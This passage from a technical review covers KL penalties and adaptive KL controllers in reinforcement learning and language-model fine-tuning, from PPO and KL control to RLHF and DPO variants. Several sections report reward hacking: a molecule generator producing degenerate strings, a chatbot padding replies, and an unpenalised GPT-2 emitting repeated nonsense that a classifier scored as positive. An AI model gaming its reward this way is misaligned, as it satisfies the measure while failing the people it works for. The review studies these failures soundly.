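Colletti and Holzinger argue that clipping and the penalty are more similar than they appear. They prove that the clipped gradient equals the gradient of a KL-penalised objective in which every sample has its own coefficient. The coefficient is zero until clipping takes effect, then takes the value that cancels the sample's gradient. On five robot tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves. But the coefficient can be negative, unlike in an ordinary KL penalty, and the proof does not show that clipping bounds the KL.

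Wang and colleagues' Truly PPO adds a KL penalty only when the policy has left the trust region and the sample's objective has improved. It raised the average reward on Walker2d from 3,276 to 4,085. *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which studies a related method, uses both clipping and a KL penalty. Strict clipping alone left training unstable and wasted many samples by setting their gradients to zero. A KL penalty stabilised training without that waste, and clipping remained useful for filtering out very large ratios.

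Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization*, went further and enforced a limit at every situation in the batch. Their method, FixPO, works in two phases:

1. During the main phase, it adjusts β after every minibatch, aiming to keep the maximum KL at about a third of the permitted limit.
2. During the "fixup" phase, it checks every situation in the batch. If any exceeds the limit, it takes gradient steps on the KL penalty alone and checks again, until all of them comply.

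The fixup phase usually needed only 5 to 10 gradient steps on top of 160. FixPO generally matched or beat other trust-region methods on the robot tasks. Its guarantee covers only the situations in the batch, and Zentner and colleagues cannot prove that the fixup phase always finishes. Enforcing the strict limit also lowered rewards on most tasks, although some runs went badly without the fixup phase.

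Zentner and colleagues also tried a constant β of 10 while keeping the fixup phase. This did very well on HalfCheetah and moderately well elsewhere, but rewards dropped sharply in some runs. They knew to try 10 only because the adaptive version had often settled between 5 and 20. These results are better evidence for adaptation than the 0.02 gap in the PPO paper, because the controller settled in a workable range and prevented some failures that occurred with a good constant.

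### Other ways to adjust the limit

FixPO treats β as a Lagrange multiplier and changes it by gradient steps. In simplified form,

new β = old β + step size × (measured KL − target)

with β kept above zero. Unlike PPO's doubling rule, this makes small corrections for small errors and large ones for large errors. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2018, also learns multipliers for its KL limits, which optimisation theory calls dual variables. It builds on the exponential update in REPS, and then limits how far the network can move while learning to imitate the result. A successor that learns from fresh data, *V-MPO* (2019), used the same learning rate in all its experiments, which the paper credits to the KL limits on each update.

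A multiplier that adds up past errors tends to overshoot. While KL is above the target, β keeps rising, even if KL has started to fall. By the time KL reaches the target, β is too high, and KL drops below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) addressed this with PID control, a standard engineering method that combines the running sum of errors (the integral term) with a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. They applied it to limits on safety costs, like those in CPO, rather than to KL, but the same overshoot can occur with any constraint that a multiplier enforces.

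A controller can also adjust the learning rate instead of the objective. One baseline in the PPO paper's robot experiments used a rule similar to the one for β to change the step size of Adam, a common optimiser, after each batch according to the KL between the old and new policies. Halving a small step cuts the KL to about a quarter. A lower learning rate shrinks later steps in every direction, whereas a KL penalty mainly discourages changes that alter the policy's behaviour.

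## How did KL targets enter language model training?

TRPO and PPO limit how far a policy diverges from its previous version in each update. The RLHF penalty on divergence from a reference model comes from a separate field called KL control. Ziegler and colleagues combined the two in 2019, when they trained GPT-2 with PPO and used a controller to keep its divergence from the starting model near a target.

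### Paying to change a system's behaviour

Control theory studies how to steer a system while minimizing a total penalty. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov started from a system's behavior without a controller, such as a random walk. The controller may change the probability of each next state, but doing so adds a penalty equal to KL(controlled, uncontrolled). It can't create a transition that the uncontrolled system never makes.

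*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a coin that the controller can bias. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has none, so a fair coin has an expected cost of 0.5. Ruling out heads has a cost of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is worse than leaving the coin fair. The best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27. The total cost is then 0.38, with 0.11 from biasing the coin and an expected 0.27 from heads.

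Todorov chose KL largely because it makes the problem easy to solve. Finding the best action usually requires a search over all the possible actions. With a KL cost, a formula gives the answer directly:

best probability of a next state ∝ uncontrolled probability × exp(−future cost from that state)

The equation for the future costs also becomes linear. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found shortest paths about five times faster than standard dynamic programming. The KL cost is also natural for physical systems. If random noise and a controlling force both push an object, the KL cost is proportional to the square of the force, a common measure of energy use.

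In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) applied the KL cost to whole trajectories instead of single steps. The best controller gives each trajectory its uncontrolled probability times exp(−total cost), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This version applies directly to language models, with a response as the trajectory, the reference model as the uncontrolled system and the reward as a negative cost.

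### From physical systems to melodies and chatbots

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a trained neural network in place of the uncontrolled system. Earlier learning methods based on KL control had measured divergence from the policy's previous version or from a uniform distribution. A trained network contains useful knowledge, so the penalty now had a new purpose, to preserve that knowledge while rewards corrected specific faults.

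Jaques and colleagues first trained a network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The tunes it generated wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. They then froze one copy of the network and trained another with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. The training objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy. Multiplying this objective by c gives the expected reward minus c times the KL divergence and doesn't change the best policy, so c plays the same role as β.

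In all three versions of the method, excessive repetition almost disappeared and the share of notes in motifs rose from 6% to at least 69%. Listeners compared pairs of melodies and significantly preferred each version to the original network. A fourth model, trained on the rules alone, drifted so far from the original that the frozen copy gave the model's notes about the same probability as random ones. Listeners did not rate that model, so the study does not show that staying close to the original made the tunes more pleasant.

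A second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the model also learned to get high rewards by generating a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon. The researchers had to add penalties for such strings. The model still tended to generate simple molecules, and the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The pretrained network already gave carbon a high probability, so keeping the model close to that network did little to discourage strings made mostly of carbon.

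Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies from more than 40 chatbots, then trained new ones on that fixed set. The reward was based mostly on whether users sounded positive, typed more, or laughed, with a bonus for asking questions. An algorithm trained on a fixed set can overestimate the value of replies that are not in the data, and it can't correct this by trying them. A penalty for diverging from the pretrained model steers it away from those replies.

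Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Human raters scored each chatbot on five seven-point scales. The three versions with KL control averaged totals of 14.0 to 14.7 points, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 for the three without it. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but raters did not score their quality any higher. The penalty had kept training from ruining the model, but the rewards captured only part of what people wanted from a conversation.

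### The best policy under a penalty

The formula for the best trajectories also shows what a KL penalty does to a language model. For one prompt, let ρ(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to response y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln( π(y)/ρ(y) ) ]

The policy that maximises it follows in three steps:

1. Define π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
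2. Solve this for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π, π\*).
3. Z does not depend on the policy, and KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π\*.

So the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results. REPS uses the same form for a single update, with the old policy in place of the reference model and η in place of β.

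Suppose the reference model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | KL(policy, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.12 nats |
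| 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 nats |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 3.67 nats |

At β = 1, the policy still mostly gives the usual response. At β = 0.25, it mostly gives the third response, which the reference model gives only 1% of the time. As β approaches zero, the policy almost always gives the third response, and KL approaches its maximum of ln 100, about 4.61 nats.

The first halving of β adds 0.8 nats of divergence and the second adds 2.75. Predicting these increases requires the probability and reward of every possible response, which nobody has for a real language model. An engineer who picks β therefore has little idea in advance how much divergence it will produce.

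### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by how well it fits new evidence, and rescales the results into posterior probabilities. The formula for the best policy has the same structure. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence, which makes the best policy the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution that a model can represent.

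On this reading, the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among responses that tie. A flawed reward or poor exploration can make this collapse worse, but it can happen without either. Korbak and colleagues argue that we usually don't want a language model to keep repeating one response, even if it is the best one. They concede that a single best output might be enough for translation or summarisation, but point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

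The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Training can fail because the target does not match what people want or because the optimiser does not reach it. The target does not have to come from a numerical reward. For a strict rule, such as a ban on swearing, it can be the reference model's distribution with the forbidden responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. A developer can sample from that target without training by drawing responses from the reference model until one follows the rule. The KL divergence of the target from the reference model is 0.11 nats if the reference model breaks the rule 10% of the time and 4.6 nats if it does so 99% of the time.

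Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term ruins the model, while some methods that only minimise a divergence work well. The dispute is mostly about framing, because the penalised objective and its solution are the same in both accounts.

The Bayesian account also does not determine the value of β. In the example above, the evidence at β = 1 multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Halving β squares those factors, which has the same effect as observing the evidence twice. Bayes' rule does not specify how much evidence a reward score represents, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings.

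### Human preferences and GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty from the music and chatbot work and combined it with a reward model trained on human choices. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two involved continuing an excerpt from a book, in either a positive and happy style or a vividly descriptive one. The other two were summarising news articles and summarising posts from the website Reddit. For each task, the process was:

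1. The starting model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a person chose the best one.
2. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices. They scaled its scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's text.
3. PPO trained the policy on two million responses, using the reward model's score minus a penalty.
4. For some runs, people also judged new responses from the policy during training, and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model.

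The modified reward for a response y to a prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

The penalty on a single response is negative when the policy is less likely than the reference model to write that response. Its average over the policy's own responses is β times KL(policy, reference).

The reference model was a modified version of GPT-2. For the style tasks, the researchers first trained it further on books. For every task, they also sharpened its probabilities, making likely tokens even more likely, and measured divergence from this sharpened model.

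The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, keep the continuations coherent, and encourage varied output. In the style tasks, the researchers regard it as part of the task definition, because the reward specifies only the style and the reference model supplies everything else that makes a good continuation.

### A controller for comparing runs

The controller had a modest purpose. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. That made them hard to compare, since a policy that has moved further can earn a higher reward simply because it has moved further. For some experiments they therefore fixed the KL and let β vary:

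error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 8 nats. If the measured KL is 8.8, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the measured KL is 16, the error is 1, but the limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the largest change the rule allows in one step. PPO's rule, by contrast, doubles or halves β.

PPO's KL target applies to each update separately, while this controller's target limits how far the policy can diverge from the reference model over the whole run.

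The KL target was 6 nats per continuation for the descriptive style, 10 for the positive style, and 8 for a test with an artificial reward. At 10 nats, the policy gives its typical continuation about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model does, compared with about 400 times at 6 nats.

After training on only 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. The experiments did not compare the controller with a fixed β, so they do not show that the controller improved the text.

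The team used the controller for only some of the tasks in the paper that introduced it to language models. For summarisation, they used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### How much reward a nat buys

In the test with the artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues could compare PPO with the best achievable policy. They replaced the human judges with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which scored how positive a text was, so they had the exact reward for any continuation. They used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

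"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" estimated the best policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(reward/β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient. Repeating this for different values of β gave an estimate of the highest reward achievable at each KL. Policies trained with PPO on two million continuations earned much less reward at the same KL, although longer training closed most of the gap. Policies trained to the same KL target can therefore earn different rewards.

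Rewards kept rising as the divergence grew, while the text became less natural. The researchers could not estimate the frontier at these larger divergences because the best continuations are too rare in samples from the reference model. At 20 nats, a typical continuation from the policy might appear once in several hundred million samples from the reference model.

This experiment optimised the classifier directly, so the reward was correct by definition. The language became less natural because the model was optimised for a reward that measured only one quality of the text. The classifier was also a poor substitute for people's idea of a happy continuation. Human judges preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier 77% of the time.

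### What happened without the penalty

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in the artificial test, the policy produced nonsense. It gave almost the same answer to every prompt shown in the paper, a string that included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier still rated the output 99.97% positive on average.

They also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output. This tests which part of the penalty matters, because KL can be split in two:

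−KL(policy, reference) = entropy of the policy + average of ln ρ(y) over the policy's responses

The first term, entropy, rewards variety, and the second rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. With the entropy bonus alone, the policy produced more varied nonsense and scored just as highly, so it was the second term that kept the text readable. The paper prints samples for only three prompts, but the failure is obvious in all of them.

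The music experiments had tested the opposite case, a version of Sequence Tutor that rewarded notes with high probability under the frozen network but had no entropy term. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those from the best version with both terms.

### Fluent text can still be bad

A bug in one run showed that the KL penalty does not ensure acceptable content. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training rewarded the worst-rated text while still keeping the policy close to natural language. The human judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

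The summarisation models trained only with human feedback copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of comparisons. But they also slightly preferred a much simpler method that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some judges checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Copied sentences are fluent, so a penalty for unnatural text would do little to prevent copying.

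For summarisation, the researchers also addressed the reward model's limited range directly by retraining it 19 times during each run on judgments that included the policy's latest responses, so it could learn to score the text the policy was now writing. About 65% of the time, judges preferred the resulting summaries to those from a run whose reward model was trained only on the starting model's text. The researchers caution that separate runs vary considerably. Continuous retraining made the system harder to debug and the quality of the human judgments harder to check, so they recommended collecting judgments in large batches instead.

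### The move to fixed coefficients

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed that advice at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and worked much more closely with the people judging the summaries. Their reference model had already been trained on human-written summaries. They kept the same form of modified reward, but used a fixed β of 0.05 in their main runs.

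Stiennon and colleagues gave only two reasons for the penalty: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of responses, and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. They no longer needed the penalty to define part of the task, because the judges now assessed the whole summary, including its accuracy and coverage. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples.

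OpenAI's next major project, InstructGPT, trained GPT-3 models to follow a wide range of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares fixed values of β using human ratings of the resulting models. Both no penalty and a β of 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty still mattered even though the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which also helped the model retain its earlier abilities.

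A search like this chooses β by the quality of the final model. It suits a team that wants one good model, whereas the controller was meant to make separate runs comparable. The best β also depends on the task and the scale of the reward. For small models trained on mathematics, *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that removing the penalty gave similar performance to using a default β of 0.001.

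## What does steering to a target achieve that a fixed coefficient does not?

In theory, a KL target and a fixed β can produce the same policy, because every reachable target corresponds to one value of β. In the earlier example with three responses, a target of 0.92 nats gives the same policy as a fixed β of 0.5.

A controller cannot improve on the best fixed β if training runs all the way to the optimum. It can still hold separate runs at the same divergence so they can be compared, and keep the penalty in proportion to the reward when the reward changes scale. Both benefits follow from arithmetic. A controller may also lead the policy along a better path, which matters because real runs stop short of the optimum. This has to be tested by experiment, and many of the experiments lack a well-tuned fixed β for comparison.

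### Comparing runs and rescaling rewards

Ziegler and colleagues introduced their controller so that they could compare runs at the same divergence from the reference model. Without a controller, one can train each method with several fixed values of β and plot the score against the divergence. The plot shows whether one method is better at every divergence, but it takes several runs per method. With a controller, one run per method is enough, but the comparison holds only at the target divergence.

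As the two-token example showed, rescaling the reward changes the best policy under a fixed β but not under a KL limit. A controller adjusts β to match the new scale, so engineers who replace a reward model during a project don't have to search for β again.

GRPO removes much of this problem without a controller. It divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) turned off this rescaling to stabilise training. Its experiments on human preference data used the 2019 controller with a KL target of 0.1.

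### How the 2019 controller behaves

Because the 2019 rule changes β by at most 2% per update, doubling β takes about 35 updates. That is a small part of a run with roughly 2,000 updates, but nearly a third of a run with 120.

Small steps make the controller less sensitive to noise. KL estimates are noisy because the log-ratio varies a lot from one response to the next. If its standard deviation is 4 nats, the standard error of the average is 0.13 nats over 1,000 responses and 0.57 nats over 50. With a target of 8 nats, an error of 0.57 nats changes β by 0.7%, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel over many updates.

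The disadvantage is that the divergence from the reference model responds slowly to a change in β. A new β affects only later gradient steps, while the divergence results from every step so far and falls only as the policy moves back towards the reference. Because log β is a running sum of past errors, this controller tends to overshoot, as the multiplier rules for PPO do.

At the start of a run, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so KL is zero, and β falls by 2% per update until KL reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its starting value. If the starting value was right for the target, the penalty is now 7.5 times too weak, so KL continues past the target and β needs at least 102 updates to recover. If KL is only 10% above the target, β rises by 1% per update and recovery takes about 200 updates.

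Some targets are impossible to reach. Suppose a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Giving all the probability to its existing correct answers, in their existing proportions, requires a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Diverging further earns no more reward. With a target of 2 nats, KL stays about 30% below the target and β falls by 2% at every update. After 500 updates, β is about 1/24,000 of its starting value, so the penalty has effectively disappeared. This does no immediate harm, but if a change in the questions or the reward then pushes KL above the target, β needs about 500 updates to recover.

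Limits on β, like those in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, prevent this runaway. But if reaching the target requires a β below the lower limit, the divergence stays below the target.

*Pixelis* (2026) trains a model to reason about images and uses PID control to keep the KL divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 nats. The controller smooths the measured KL over time, limits the accumulated error, and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. The paper uses settings chosen because they kept overshoot below 10%, and it reports that KL settled faster and overshot less than with purely proportional updates. These results measure how well the rule controls KL, not whether it produces a better model.

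### Feedback and schedules take different paths

A schedule that fixes β in advance avoids problems with noise and lag because it never measures KL. An annealed schedule starts with a strong penalty and weakens it, whereas a controller with a constant target usually does the reverse, weakening the penalty while KL is still low and strengthening it later. A trainer who wants feedback without that early weakening could start with a low target and raise it during the run.

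*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about a weak penalty early on. In one constructed problem, the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. Ordinary gradient training raises the average reward but makes the best response exponentially rarer, so the policy almost stops learning from it. This happens even with exact gradients, and a fixed KL penalty does not prevent it.

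A smaller example shows how the best response can lose probability while the reward rises:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.741 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.200 | 0.162 |

The policy here has one adjustable score per response, and the step size is 1. The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76. The good response gains the most because the gradient for each score is multiplied by the response's current probability, and the good response is seven times as common as the best one.

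A strong penalty would keep the policy from moving so far towards the good response, but it would also prevent it from ever reaching the best one. Huang and colleagues show that a fixed β must be very small for the final reward to come close to the maximum, and a β that small gives little protection early in training. Their problem is a worst case with a single prompt, so it does not show how often this happens with real language models. But it shows that two runs with the same final β can have very different chances of reaching the optimum in a reasonable time.

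### A different β for each example

Several methods adjust β based on how the model is doing on a response, a pair or a batch. Most have no KL target, so they do not hold the divergence at a particular level.

Some of these methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy so that β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) replaces the reward, where π is the policy's probability and ρ the reference model's. Training raises this implicit reward for the response people preferred and lowers it for the other. The difference between the two responses' log-ratios is the margin, M.

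β-DPO (2024) chooses one β for each batch and raises it when the average margin is large. The idea is that a large margin indicates an obvious difference in quality, from which the model has little left to learn. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose β separately for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, works as follows:

1. It estimates how strongly the model would favour the preferred response if β were slightly lower or slightly higher. The estimate combines the outputs of the policy and the reference model, which DPO has already computed.
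2. If a lower β would separate the two responses better, it uses the lower value for that pair. If a higher β would, it uses the higher value. Otherwise it leaves β alone.
3. After the update, the average of these values becomes the starting β for the next batch.

The following scores are win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two chatbot benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. TR-DPO is DPO with a reference model that changes during training, either in jumps or gradually.

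| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | – |
| TR-DPO, jumps | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, gradual | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

Lee and colleagues took all the scores except their own from other papers, so differences in training could explain part of the gaps. A second experiment provides better evidence. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on dialogues with each method, using β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and had an automatic preference model judge the responses. The best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model, so the advantage was not due to a single badly chosen β.

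β-DPO and ε-DPO make opposite choices. β-DPO raises β for pairs with large margins, while ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs with small ones, where the model is unsure which response is better. Both report gains over ordinary DPO, which makes it hard to accept either explanation of why adaptation helps.

Methods that train on the model's own responses also differ in whether they weaken or strengthen the penalty for better responses. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) weakens it. Its method, ADRPO, sets the coefficient to β₀ minus the response's advantage, with the advantage limited to the range from −β₀ to β₀, so the coefficient runs from zero to 2β₀. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a computer screen, strengthens the penalty as the reward rises.

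With GRPO, ADRPO's rule mostly alternates between two coefficients. Fan and colleagues set β₀ to 0.04, but GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of about 1, so most of them lie outside the permitted range. As a result, nearly all above-average responses get no penalty and nearly all below-average ones get a coefficient of 0.08. On an audio reasoning test, ADRPO scored 76.0% and GRPO with a fixed β of 0.04 scored 74.2%. On the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ADRPO reached about five times GRPO's final reward. Fan and colleagues made the comparison even by matching β₀ to the baseline's β, but they took 0.04 from earlier work instead of tuning it, so a smaller fixed penalty might have produced some of the same gain.

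Tuning a fixed β can help a lot. *GuirlVG* reports clear improvements from tuning alone, before the adaptive rule is added. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a fixed β of 0.0001 beat 0.001.

New methods often change other things along with β. *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lowers β when the model gets most of a batch wrong and raises it when the model gets most of it right. It also favours training questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. Given 32 attempts per problem, its 8-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition (76.67%), compared with 19 (63.33%) for GRPO. This comparison does not separate the effect of adjusting β from the effect of choosing questions. Across six benchmarks, the average gain with 32 attempts was 2.66 percentage points.

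### A KL target inside DPO

DualLoop-DPO, from *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026), combines adaptation to each batch with a KL target. A fast loop raises β for batches on which the model is uncertain. A slow loop smooths the measured KL and adjusts the underlying β to bring KL towards 0.04.

The study tested fixed β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, of which 0.2 performed best. Two language models judged responses to 200 prompts and chose DualLoop-DPO over the best fixed version in 86.3% of comparisons and over an annealed version in 86.0%. Removing the smoothing reduced the win rate from 86% to 78%, and removing the fast loop reduced it to 80%.

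The best fixed β in the search was the largest one tried, so a higher value might have done better. DualLoop-DPO's fast loop can easily exceed that value. With an underlying β of 0.1, for example, a batch entropy of 0.5 gives a β of 0.3. DualLoop-DPO may therefore have won only because it trained with a larger β.

Chai's slow loop raises β when KL is too high, which may also be the wrong direction in a short training run. A higher β would reduce the divergence at the optimum, but early in training it moves the policy away from the reference faster, and training lasted only 120 steps on about 300 pairs. The size of a DPO update is proportional to β · σ(−βM), where M is the margin and σ is the logistic function. At the start, M is zero and this equals β/2, so doubling β doubles the update. Raising β shrinks the updates only when βM exceeds about 1.28, which at β = 0.2 means a margin of 6.4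 nats. Chai also writes that a high β causes drift.

The win rates are hard to reconcile too. In the 50-prompt search, the judges preferred the best fixed version to the untrained model 92% and 84% of the time. If DualLoop-DPO really beats that version 86% of the time, the preference model behind DPO implies that it should beat the untrained model about 98% of the time, but the reported figure is 87%. The study used one random seed and its judges often disagreed, so it is weak evidence that a KL target improves DPO. On prompts designed to test safety, the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model only 30.5% of the time.

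### Moving the reference model

Trainers can also relax the penalty by changing the reference model, the model from which they measure divergence. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically replaces it with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does the same because the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy changes less and less. It also resets the optimiser's stored state each time, and that reset could account for some of the renewed progress.

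A reset works because, at the penalised optimum, reward and penalty push the policy equally hard in opposite directions. Making the current policy the reference reduces the KL divergence and its gradient to zero. The reward still pushes the policy, so it moves until the two balance again.

If each round reaches its optimum, round n multiplies the original probabilities by exp(n · reward/β). This is the same policy that a single run with a penalty of β/n would reach. In the three-response example with β = 1, the rounds go as follows:

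| Round | Average reward | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 nats | 0.12 nats |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.28 nats | 0.92 nats |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.30 nats | 2.49 nats |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.15 nats | 3.67 nats |

The measured divergence never exceeds 0.30 nats, and the four measurements add up to 0.85, but the policy ends 3.67 nats from the original model. With enough rounds, it gives the third response almost every time, as it would without a penalty.

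Huang and colleagues argue that resets are better than a weak penalty, even though both can lead to the same policy. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close enough to its reference for gradient steps to work well. If every round is solved exactly, the best response becomes more probable each time, and after n rounds the average reward is within β · ln(C)/n of the maximum, where C is the average number of attempts the original model needs to produce a best response. With C = 6 and β = 1, 18 rounds are enough to come within 0.1. In their worst-case problem, a simplified PPO with resets avoids the exponential delay. The proof for that algorithm assumes the reward is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response. It also assumes a higher reward is better, so the result offers no protection when the reward is flawed.

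Experiments that include tuned baselines give mixed results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resets worked better than lowering a fixed β on a summarisation task, but were not consistently better than a tuned penalty on a second dataset.

A running average moves the reference gradually instead of in jumps. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) updates the reference model's parameters every ten training steps, keeping 99% of the old values and adding 1% of the policy's. At that rate, the original reference's share of the average falls to half after about 690 steps.

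Their analysis shows how this changes the effect of the penalty. Suppose the reward pushes the policy's parameters with a constant gradient g in a direction where the Fisher matrix has curvature λ. With learning rate α, and a reference that keeps a fraction η of its old values at each step, the gap between the policy and the reference settles at

αg / [(1 − η) + αβλ]

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the gap settles at g/(βλ), where the penalty cancels the reward and the policy stops. If η is below 1, the reference keeps following the policy, which continues to move at a fraction (1 − η)/[(1 − η) + αβλ] of its speed without a penalty. When αβλ equals 1 − η, for example, this fraction is one half. The penalty then slows the policy's movement away from the original model but doesn't limit the total distance.

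The same analysis gives an upper limit on β. If αβλ exceeds η in any direction, the policy overshoots the reference and swings back and forth. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η, the swings grow, so a controller that raises β too far can make training unstable.

Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2% accuracy over seven datasets. Replacing the fixed reference with the running average raised this to 34.8%, and a less noisy KL estimate brought it to 42.3%. They list only one value of β, 0.001, so the result does not show whether a fixed reference with a smaller β would have done as well.

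Lee and colleagues compared TR-DPO, which updates its reference model during training, with DPO and ε-DPO. Across four values of β, both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO or ε-DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same divergence.

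## How do practitioners choose and measure the penalty?

A KL target needs to specify whether it applies per token or per sequence, because 10 nats averages 0.42 nats per token over a 24-token continuation but only 0.001 over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. The measured KL also depends on how the trainer estimates it, and the choice of estimator can change how the penalty affects the policy.

### Estimating KL from samples

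The trainer knows the probability that each model gave to every token the policy wrote. For one of these tokens, let r be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimates of KL(policy, reference) from a single sample:

k1 = −ln r

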